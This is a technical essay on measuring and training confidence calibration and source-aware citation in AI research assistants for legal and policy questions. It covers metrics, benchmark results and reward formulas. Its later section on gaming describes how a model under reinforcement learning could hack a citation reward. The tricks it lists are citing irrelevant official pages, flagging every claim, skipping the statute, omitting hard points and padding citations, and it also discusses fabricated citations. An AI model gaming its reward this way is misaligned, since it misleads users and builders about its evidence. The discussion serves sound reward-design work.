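Discrimination is the ability to give right claims more confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

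AUROC = P(a random right claim has higher confidence than a random wrong one) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5.

In a made-up example, an assistant makes 100 claims. Sixty rest on official text and are right 95 per cent of the time, and 40 rest on commentary and are right 70 per cent of the time. In total, 57 + 28 = 85 claims are right. One model assigns 85 per cent confidence to every claim, and another assigns 95 per cent to the claims based on official text and 70 per cent to those based on commentary.

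| | States 85% throughout | States 95% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE over all claims | 0 | 0 |
| Error on official text | 10 points too low | 0 |
| Error on commentary | 15 points too high | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 | 0.6 × 0.0475 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.1125 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is wrong for each of the two groups. A reader who checks every claim given less than 80 per cent confidence would check none of the first model's claims. The same reader would check 40 of the second model's claims and catch 12 of the 15 errors.

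The first model's perfect score also depends on the mix of sources. If the next job has 20 claims from official text and 80 from commentary, only 75 will be right, and a model that still states 85 per cent will be 10 points too confident. The second model will still be calibrated. A builder should therefore calculate ECE separately for each source class, and also report a Brier score and AUROC.

### Four uncertainties in one number

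A company asks how long it has to report an incident under SB 53, and the assistant answers "15 days, 75 per cent confident". The answer could be wrong for four reasons. The assistant may not have found the document that controls the question, or the document may be out of date. The assistant may have misread it, for example by counting the 15 days from the incident instead of from its discovery. Or the law may be unsettled, so that lawyers disagree about whether this event counts as an incident.

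Suppose the assistant has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding each of three of these problems and an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the fourth. Multiplying gives about 75 per cent whichever problem is the fourth, so the company can't tell from that figure what to do next. If the doubt is about the date, because the legislature's site didn't load, the company can resolve it in a few minutes by looking for amendments. If the law is unsettled, more searching won't help and the company needs a lawyer.

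Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. If two steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, both could succeed anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on how often their failures coincide. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole, because each step builds on the agent's earlier output and the errors are correlated.

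The assistant should report the four separately:

| Uncertainty | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Was the document found? | Source class, and whether the assistant opened it | Official text, opened |
| Is it current? | Version and date of the last check | Chapter 138 of 2025, no amendment found on the date of the search |
| Was it read correctly? | A percentage, from the record of similar readings | 97% |
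| Is the law settled? | "Settled" or "unsettled", with any forecast kept apart | Unsettled for near misses |

The first two rows can come directly from the provenance record. Most readers will want only the row that could change their decision, so the rest can stay in the record.

Some research systems already distinguish two of these quantities. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) recommends separate estimates of confidence in the current answer and credibility of the incoming evidence, and *Double-Calibration* (2026) produces one figure for the retrieved evidence and another for the final answer. *AB-RAG* (2026) instead adds together the model's certainty, the answer's agreement with the retrieved passages, and how cleanly the search separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones. An answer based on a news story that plainly states the wrong deadline could score well on all three.

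### How well calibrated are recent models?

The broadest recent test, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, word lookup (such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel) and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. The main measure was the Brier score, because expected calibration error changes with the number of bins. Guessing among four options and always stating 25 per cent would score 0.1875.

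| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 82.7 per cent. Stating 82.7 per cent confidence in every answer would have scored 0.143, so its lower score of 0.103 means its confidence also tended to be higher when it was right. The human baseline is one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. None of the questions is about law, and newer models have since replaced all the leaders in the table.

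Calibration results on legal questions are scarce. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only the facts of 200 European Court of Human Rights cases and asked for the probability that the court had found a violation. It had done so in half of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.158 for Claude and 0.205 for GPT-5.5, with AUROC of 0.83 and 0.85. A simple statistical model that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.84, so the language models' ability to read the facts added very little. Saka works for a legal AI company, though the results don't favor legal AI. The cases are public, so the models may have seen some of the judgments in training.

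The same study shows that a wrong assumption about how common violations are can ruin calibration. When Saka combined the models' scores for individual facts using formulas that assumed the training data's violation rate of 89.8 per cent, ECE rose to about 0.46 for both models.

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested consumer chatbots on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law. ChatGPT gave 4 wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10, Perplexity gave 9 and Meta AI gave 19. On the ten scenarios about specific relief, which a 2018 amendment had changed, accuracy fell to between 50 and 70 per cent. The prompt told each chatbot to act as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which probably raised the stated confidence, as the researchers acknowledge.

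Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text, on matching citations to holdings. One of them, Jev, had an ECE of 0.056. Demir then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to copy Jev's probabilities on 10,000 items. Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.025 after about 90 minutes on one graphics card. It still picked a wrong holding in 31 per cent of the items where no option was right, although good calibration made the errors easier to find.

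Checking answers with a second model helped more. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4 per cent of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, the figure fell to 9.4 per cent. But people would have to review 12.7 per cent of items unnecessarily, up from 3.0 per cent.

A policy assistant most needs calibration on claims about current statutes and regulations when it can search, but none of these studies measured that. Outside law, search seems to help a great deal. In *Don't Think Twice!* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned scientific statements to the right confidence category 48.7 per cent of the time from memory and 89.3 per cent with web search, a far larger gain than extra reasoning produced.

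### Does stated confidence follow the source?

A model should be less confident when its evidence is secondhand. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether this happens in short everyday scenarios. A model gave a probability for a hypothesis, then gave another after reading one more sentence, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The new sentence moved the probability by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the "Someone said that" wording reduced the movement, by 2 to 9 points. Nobody knows how large the discount should be in these scenarios, so the result can't show that the model's discount is too small. It does suggest that builders shouldn't count on the model to discount hearsay heavily unprompted.

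*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found no significant difference in three models' confidence when the label on a comment's source changed. This may have been the correct response, because the task was to spot bad arguments, and whether an argument is bad doesn't depend on who makes it.

Models also express more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers asked models for their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the figures should have added up to 100 per cent. They added up to between 198 and 315 per cent when the answer appeared as the model's own, and between 135 and 243 per cent when it appeared as the user's. An assistant might get a less inflated estimate by presenting its claim as somebody else's to a fresh copy of the model.

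### Rewarding accurate confidence

The standard way to train a reasoning model pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then costs nothing, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the payment. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), makes the model state a confidence p after its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty:

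Reward = y − (p − y)²

A right answer at 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90 per cent confidence, but only 0.01 at 10 per cent.

A model gains nothing by deliberately choosing a wrong answer and stating zero confidence to avoid the penalty. If an answer has a chance t of being right and the model states confidence p, the expected reward is t² − (p − t)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer with the highest t and stating t as its confidence. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a calibrated answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better with a certainly wrong answer at zero confidence, which scores 0.

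Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model had to learn when its evidence was incomplete. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
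|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to rate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR sacrificed almost no accuracy and needed no second model. But an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and a model trained on trivia would probably need further training on legal claims.

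A later study found that this training can produce a model close to the "85 per cent throughout" one. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't improve. Before training, the models they examined stated a confidence below 50 per cent in fewer than 5 per cent of responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so it mostly shifted the model's stated confidence among a few high values.

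Their remedy is to do a round of ordinary fine-tuning first, on examples spread evenly across the confidence range. Each example's target is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the result of the attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60 per cent of the time, a right attempt gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. This improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

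### Long answers with many claims

RLCR produces one confidence figure per answer, but a policy report may contain dozens of claims. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* that a reader who knows only that a response has 0.7 confidence can't tell which sentence to trust.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model rated each sentence against evidence, and the reward depended on how closely the two scores matched, with a logarithmic penalty for confident errors. The trained models were better calibrated than the alternatives on three sets of questions, and about 20 times faster than methods that generate many answers and compare them. Scoring whole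 sentences is awkward for law, though, because a sentence such as "Developers have 15 days, and small companies are exempt" would get a single score even if one claim were true and the other false.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, which splits an answer into single claims and gives each a confidence figure. Liu and Wang found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together, as RLCR does, worked badly for long answers. As the model's claims improved, the easiest way for it to increase its reward was to state high confidence for all of them. They therefore trained the model in stages. It first learned the format, then learned from pairs of answers that contained the same claims with better and worse confidence figures. In the last stage, they rewarded accurate claims while keeping that training from affecting the confidence figures.

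The results were mixed. On FactBench, a set of long factual questions, ECE improved from 0.162 to 0.136 and AUROC from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7 to 65.9 per cent, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. The AUROC of 0.667 is lower than the one in the invented 95-and-70 example, where the only information was the kind of source.

Abbasli and colleagues scored single claims without training, using the model's own verification and agreement between repeated answers. For GPT-4o, expected calibration error was 0.006 on trivia questions. It was 0.412 on TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions and false premises, because the model was consistently and confidently wrong. Having a second model cross-examine the answer cut this to 0.112. A question about a registry the GDPR never created also rests on a false premise, so the assistant's confidence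 is a poor substitute for looking for the passage.

### Confidence in research agents

A research agent's confidence should change as it reads. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent for its confidence after each search and again after its final answer. Without special training, the agent's confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) just after the last search than after the answer, although it had seen the same evidence both times. It may be better to ask the model how good the evidence is before it commits to an answer.

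DualStake then trains both figures with a reward that works like a bet:

Stake reward = (2q − 1) × c

Here c is the stated confidence, kept between 0.1 and 0.9, and q is the answer's correctness, from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over eight sets of questions for Qwen2.5-7B, which searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 0.518 | 0.552 | 0.497 |
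| The same, confidence rescaled afterwards | 37.0% | 0.151 | 0.538 | 0.249 |
| RLCR | 36.7% | 0.188 | 0.682 | 0.258 |
| DualStake | 37.5% | 0.178 | 0.712 | 0.220 |

Rescaling gave the lowest ECE, but its confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. DualStake did better than rescaling, and modestly better than RLCR, on the measures that matter for choosing what to check. However, DualStake's reward has the theoretical flaw of encouraging overconfidence. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the best bet is the maximum, so the reward favours stating 90 per cent, whereas RLCR's favours stating 60.

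*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a method called progressive confidence estimation. A planner divides a report into small questions. For each one, a model reasons, searches and reads in a loop, and a component trained to estimate confidence updates a score at every step. The score can fall when new evidence conflicts with the emerging answer. On xBench-DeepSearch, a set of hard search questions, the method had a normalised expected calibration error of 0.34 (lower is better), compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for the weakest baseline.

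An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34 is large and barely better than that of a general model from 2025, though Yuan and colleagues describe it as notably low. They write that the confidence score reflects how well the evidence supports the current conclusion and isn't a direct estimate of the chance that the final answer is right, so ECE is an odd test for it. They measured calibration only on the small questions, so the results don't show whether the confidence figures in a finished report are reliable.

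Calibration may be worse on longer tasks. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence near the end.

None of these training methods uses the type of source as an input. RLCR varies how much evidence is missing, and DualStake reads only Wikipedia. A builder can account for source type without training a model by marking past claims right or wrong, calculating the share that were right for each type, and showing that share with new claims from the same type of source. This fits the advice in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which found that agents' raw confidence is useful for ranking but too high to read as a probability without recalibration.

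### Probability where the law is unsettled

A sceptical lawyer may object that "60 per cent likely to be the law" is meaningless. If no court has decided whether a near miss is a "critical safety incident", there may be no right answer yet for the assistant to be 60 per cent sure of. The measures in this section also need an outcome y of 0 or 1, which an open legal question doesn't have.

The usual reply is to forecast an event that could happen. In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as a prediction of what courts will do. "A California appeals court would count this near miss as an incident, if the question reached it by 2030" is a forecast that a ruling could prove right or wrong. Where litigation is unlikely, the forecast could be about a panel, such as "most of five specialists, answering separately, would count it."

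Forecasts like these can be calibrated. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, predicted whether each of 102,721 American civil cases would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. Their statistical model used only documents filed up to the date of the forecast, and they tested it on the most recent fifth of the cases. It was right 61 per cent of the time overall, and 95 to 97 per cent of the time when it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 per cent. Richer information about the facts, judge and lawyers improved forecasts for predictable cases but added little for unpredictable ones, so some of the uncertainty evidently comes from the dispute itself rather than from the research. Lawyers' own forecasts are often poorly calibrated, according to earlier work that Lera and colleagues cite, so their forecasts aren't obviously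 better than the model's.

Language models can learn this kind of forecasting too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a model trained with a Brier reward on 7,076 questions about news events. On 965 new questions, the model had a Brier score of 0.165 and an expected calibration error of 0.057. Always predicting the base rate of 28.5 per cent would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

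The reply has limits. Facts, money or a missed deadline can decide a lawsuit, so predicting who wins is different from predicting how a court would read a clause. Many clauses never reach a court, and those that do tend to be the contested ones. A panel is easier to arrange, but its members may all have read the same client note. A forecast is often what a company needs to plan its compliance, but it is of little use to a judge, who can't settle a question by predicting the decision.

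The Indian study contains a good test case. In 2022 India's Supreme Court held that the 2018 amendment didn't apply to earlier contracts, and in late 2024 it recalled that judgment. John and colleagues write that a reliable system should flag the uncertainty, yet they asked for a definitive verdict in their prompt. An assistant that isn't required to give a verdict should first say that the point is unsettled and cite the recalled ruling. If it adds a percentage, it should name the court and the question, as in "about 60 per cent that the Supreme Court will apply the amendment to older contracts when it next decides the point". It should use a separate field for its confidence that the Court recalled its judgment, which should be close to 100 per cent once it has opened the order.

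## Training a model to use sources this way

Developers who want an assistant to look for official text, flag secondhand claims and discount repetition can ask for these habits in the model's instructions, enforce them with separate software, or train them into the model.

### Instructions, software or weights

Instructions cost almost nothing, take effect at once and work with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. But general advice tends to have little effect. In a small test for *ConflictScore* (2026), researchers asked gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to assess how trustworthy its documents were before it rewrote its answers. Its score on the TruthfulQA questions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. Specific information about each source seems to work better. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) gave models background on the media outlets behind conflicting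 evidence. This generally improved their fact-checking, though some models benefited much less than others.

Separate software is the best way to check facts such as whether a page loaded and whether a quotation matches the file. It applies the same rule every time, and a builder can update it in minutes when an agency moves to a new web address. It can also keep a judgement the same from one model to the next, as LaunderBench does with its fixed evidence labels. But software that checks a finished claim can't supply the search query that would have found the statute.

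Training suits skills that are hard to write down as rules, such as choosing a search query or recognising that a passage depends on a definition elsewhere. It is expensive and slow to revise, so a model shouldn't rely on it for facts that change, such as the date from which a regulation applies. Training can also teach a bad habit that nobody notices for months.

Nobody seems to have compared software, instructions, and training on the same legal questions. A sensible starting point is to let software handle the records, keep the current rules in the instructions, and train the model only where it still searches badly or words its claims badly.

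### Learning from labelled documents

An early training method was credibility-aware generation. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024), Pan, Cao and colleagues labelled documents as high, medium or low in credibility and trained models to take the labels into account.

The training data consisted of about 15,000 examples made from existing question sets. Software labelled each document or sentence by how closely it matched the question. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the labelled documents and the right answer, and wrote an explanation that led from the documents to the answer. The models trained on these explanations. Because GPT-3.5 already had the answer, it didn't need to be good at weighing credibility itself.

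For testing, the researchers combined three things into one label:

Credibility = min(max(R − floor(T ÷ threshold), 1), S)

R is the document's relevance and S is the reliability of its source, both rated from 1 to 3. T is the time between the document's publication and the question. The table shows scores on two of the test sets. One included outdated news, and at least half of the documents in the other were fake articles.

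| Model | Outdated news | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no labels | 0.579 | 0.231 |
| ChatGPT, labels in the prompt | 0.673 | 0.408 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no labels | 0.598 | 0.204 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, labels in the prompt | 0.679 | 0.315 |
| Mistral-7B trained to use labels | 0.835 | 0.613 |

The labels helped the untrained models, but training helped much more. These models are now very old, and the fake-news test was easier than real research because every fake article had a low reliability score and every real one had a high score. An assistant would first have to label its sources correctly. Still, the training labels measured only relevance, and the model later used labels that also reflected age and reliability, so a model might learn to use a source class label in the same way.

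The formula suits news better than law. Suppose the threshold is one year and someone asks about SB 53 in December 2026. The statute is 14 months old, so its credibility falls from 3 to 2, the same score as a week-old client note from a source of medium reliability. For legal questions, a builder should check whether the text is still in force instead of using the document's age.

In later supervised work, Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to counter repetition bias. Much of the recent research on citations instead uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts.

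### Building examples for policy questions

Either kind of training needs examples in which the right answer depends on which sources are available. A builder can make several examples from one question by changing the documents. The table shows examples made from the question "When must a new Annex III system meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements?"

| Official text | What the assistant can find | Right answer |
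|---|---|---|
| Present | The 2026 amendment | "2 December 2027, under Article 113 as amended by Regulation 2026/1744." |
| Absent | A law firm's note | "The firm reports 2 December 2027. I did not find the text of the regulation." |
| Outdated | The Act as published in 2024 | "The 2024 text gives 2 August 2026. I could not check for later amendments." |
| Contradicted by commentary | The amendment and an article that gives the old date | "2 December 2027, under the amended Article 113. Some articles still give August 2026, the date before the amendment." |

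In the second row, the model can't tell whether the law firm is correct, so the right answer has the same form either way. The set should therefore include both accurate and inaccurate notes. In the third row, the model should look for an amendment before it answers, and the example should reward the search as well as the wording.

A model trained on these four cases alone might learn to always prefer official sources. The set also needs an official page that covers the topic without answering the question, an official summary that misstates the law, and a question about enforcement that good reporting answers better than the legal code does. If the examples use real laws, the model may already have memorized the answers. Invented statutes from invented places avoid this problem without teaching the model false dates for real laws.

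It is easier to start from the law and write the question afterwards. *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used this order for general research questions. Its software gathered documents on a topic, broke the topic into smaller questions that the documents could answer, and wrote one research question with a marking checklist. GPT-5.1 checked the results and revised 91.5 per cent of the question-and-checklist pairs that the researchers kept, so a builder who uses a model to write legal examples should expect to correct most of them. The documents came from Wikipedia and scientific papers, and the researchers acknowledge that these sources may not fully support legal work.

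In another citation dataset, *AttriCite*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a passage only if a search based on its words could find the paper it cited. That filter makes sense when the task is to find a paper, but it would be a mistake here because it would remove every case in which the official text is absent. Their test split is worth copying, though. The test passages came from a later year, and none of the papers they cited appeared in the training data. For policy work, no law in the test set should appear in training under any of its four conditions.

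### Four rewards for citations

The four systems below all use a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

DR Tulu, which came out in November 2025, is a research agent with 8 billion parameters. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, mainly rewarded it for meeting criteria that another model wrote for each question and updated during training. They added a citation reward, which scores each claim first:

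F = 2rp ÷ (r + p)

Here r is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The value of p is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation scores 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't. Then:

Citation reward = 0.6 × average F + 0.4 × share of citations that lead to a retrieved passage

A partly supported claim gets an F of 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, so a claim that overstates its source can still get two-thirds of the full score. This may be one reason DR Tulu overstated so many of its conclusions in Singha Roy and colleagues' tests, though nobody has tested the connection.

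Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, compared with 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research. On the scientific literature benchmark, citation precision rose by 25.2 points and recall by 20.0. The citation reward may have contributed little to these gains. When the researchers split a training run in two and switched this reward off in one branch, both branches performed about equally well.

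In January 2026, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, introduced citation-aware rubric rewards for questions that take several steps, such as "Who chairs the committee that wrote the law that created this agency?" A checklist has an item for each step. An item counts only if the answer names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and it connects through other supported items to the final answer. The reward is:

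Reward = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × A × (C ÷ C_best)

A is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, C is the share of checklist items that count, and C_best is the highest share in the group. A wrong answer scores 0 regardless of its citations. If a right answer has half the items and the best answer in its group has 80 per cent, the right answer scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.625, or about 0.89.

On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 24.8 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for one trained only on right answers. Rewarding citations in wrong answers as well as right ones cut a smaller model's score from 17.5 to 13.3 per cent.

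DeepRubric followed in June 2026, with this reward:

Reward = 0.5 × checklist + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The citation reward is close to DR Tulu's but adds bonuses for spreading citations through the answer and for citing up to six different sources. Zhu and colleagues' model averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks, against 68.2 for DR Tulu, with about a seventh as many training attempts. They attribute needing fewer attempts to better checklists, and their experiments don't isolate the effect of the citation reward.

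AttriCite, from September 2026, has the simplest reward. The model reads a passage with its citation removed, searches for the missing paper, and earns 1 if it picks the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise. After training on 350 passages, a 4-billion-parameter model found the right paper 59.8 per cent of the time, up from 49.4 per cent. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the model's search results 68.1 per cent of the time, up from 58.6. When it appeared, the model picked it 87.7 per cent of the time, up from 84.2. The researchers didn't compare this with ordinary supervised training on successful searches, which might have worked just as well.

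### A blog earns as much as the statute

None of the four rewards has a term for the kind of source. Suppose a model writes that developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and cites SB 53. Under DR Tulu's formula, r and p are both 1 and the citation leads to a retrieved passage, so the reward is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The reward would also be 1 if the model cited a blog post that says the same thing. If the blog post had the wrong deadline and the model repeated it, the model would still earn 1.

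The rubric reward in *Chaining the Evidence* would treat the two sources alike too, because it checks only whether the cited pages support the item. DeepRubric's bonus for citing six sources slightly favours commentary. An answer that cites only one statute would gain about 0.013 of a total reward of 1 by adding five articles, before any effect on how its citations are spread. GRPO compares answers with one another, so even this small gain could rank one answer above an otherwise equal one.

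AttriCite rewards a model for citing one particular document. If a developer made the statute the target, citing a blog would earn no reward. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the document supports the claim, and the model doesn't learn from it what to do when the official text is missing.

Some rewards in other settings depend partly on the source. *Med-R³* (2025) rewards a medical model for retrieving stronger kinds of evidence, ranking systematic reviews highest and expert opinion lowest. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) includes a "Trust" score for credibility in the reward for a model that chooses search agents. A fixed ranking of sources is riskier in policy work, where the best source depends on the claim.

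### An illustrative reward

The following reward adds source class and honest flagging. It is an illustration that nobody has tested, and the numbers in it are guesses.

Each training question has a checklist of the points that a complete answer must cover. A point scores 0 if the answer leaves it out and −1 if the answer gets it wrong or cites a passage that doesn't support it. Otherwise:

Point score = 0.6k + 0.4h

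For a claim about what a law says, k is 1 if the source is the official text, 0.5 if it is an official explanation, and 0 otherwise. Other claims need their own scale. h is 1 if the wording fits the provenance record and 0 if it doesn't. For example, the assistant can write "The section gives" about a statute it opened, but it must flag a claim based on a news story. The reward is the average over the checklist.

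When the model accurately reports what an article says, that doesn't count as an error in grading, even if the article is wrong. Otherwise the model would lose marks for mistakes it couldn't have detected.

Suppose the question is who must report incidents under SB 53 and how soon, and the statute is available. The checklist has three points: the 15-day deadline, the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, and the fact that the duty covers any frontier developer. Three answers might read:

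- **A, citing the statute:** "Section 22757.13 gives any frontier developer 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury."
- **B, citing CalMatters:** "CalMatters reports a 15-day deadline and that the law only targets companies with $500 million in annual revenue. I did not find the text of the law."
- **C, citing CalMatters:** "Only companies with $500 million in annual revenue must report, and they have 15 days."

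| Answer | 15 days | 24 hours | Who must report | Illustrative reward | DR Tulu's citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 | 1.00 |

DR Tulu's citation reward can't distinguish between the answers because each claim matches its source. DR Tulu's other criteria might catch the missing deadline or the revenue mistake, but only if the model that writes those criteria includes a check for them.

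If the statute weren't available, no honest answer could score as high as A, and B would be the best of the three. The lower maximum score doesn't matter, because GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same question.

The −1 penalty determines how confident the model should be before it makes a claim. If the model assigns probability t to its reading of the official text being right, stating that reading earns 2t − 1 on average. Reporting a news story with a flag always earns 0.4, so stating the reading earns more on average only when t is above 70 per cent. A penalty of −3 would raise that threshold to 85 per cent. A builder who also wants a confidence figure could add the Brier-based reward.

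Some evidence suggests that a model can learn to declare its sources accurately. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents to label each answer as coming from memory or from retrieved text, and rewarded them when the answer matched the source they named. For the smaller of two models, about 4 per cent of answers contained fabricated evidence, compared with 16 per cent for an earlier method. However, distinguishing memory from retrieved text is much simpler than distinguishing a statute from an article about it.

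### How a model could game it

Reinforcement learning trains a model to do whatever raises its score, including things the builder didn't intend. The easiest trick would be to cite an official page that doesn't support the claim. If the reward added half a point for support and half a point for an official source, citing an unrelated section of SB 53 would score as much as citing a blog post that gives the right deadline. *JADE* (2026) rates sources by their web domain and gives the most weight to the first one cited. Training on a score like that would encourage the model to start every answer with a government link.

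A builder can counter this by rewarding source class only after a claim passes the support check. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) used a similar order, in which a model earned a reward for choosing the right sections of law only if every law it cited had been in its prompt. The support check must also be strict. DeepRubric's judge counts a claim as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the source, so it could pass a claim that omits an exception. A builder should add the question about strength of wording that helped the judges in ForceBench, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

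A model could also play safe by flagging every claim, but under the illustrative reward, a needless flag on a claim from the statute cuts that claim's score from 1 to 0.6. This penalty works only if software fills in the provenance record, because a model that wrote its own record could make any flag look accurate. The model could also keep its flags accurate by never opening the statute, but each claim would then score only 0.4.

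That last habit could still take hold if no attempt in a group found the statute, since all the attempts would score about the same and there would be no better one to reinforce. The model should therefore train first on supervised examples of successful searches. DR Tulu's results were worse when reinforcement learning started without them. Another remedy, from *STAMP* (2026), is to give extra credit to the search or reading step that first exposed the evidence. In policy work, that would often be the step that opened the official text.

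A model can also leave out the hard claims. If the reward averaged only the claims in the answer, a report that gave the 15-day deadline but omitted the urgent one would get full marks. A fixed checklist prevents this if someone writes it from the law before training starts. Zhu and colleagues tested their checklists on 750 reports by inserting a few false facts into a copy of each. The original scored higher than the copy in 93.9 per cent of pairs when the checklist was built from the documents, and in 86.8 per cent when it was written from the question and a quick search.

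Leaving a point out is sometimes reasonable, because the −1 penalty is meant to discourage guessing. To keep the gap visible, a builder could add 0.1 to the score when the answer marks a point as open, but only if the log contains a real search for it.

Padding has already been a problem in training legal models. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) rewarded a model for the share of its statute citations that were real, and the average number of citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46 because the model was repeating itself. An answer with three real citations and one false one scores 75 per cent, but if it gives each real citation four times, it scores 12 out of 13, or 92 per cent. The checklist removes that incentive by scoring each point once. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages per answer, so that a model can't raise its score by citing everything it found.

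Training may already push models towards citing too much. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models. A scoring model based only on surface features of citations rated those models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they cited more. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since the models may have been following the instruction to cite.

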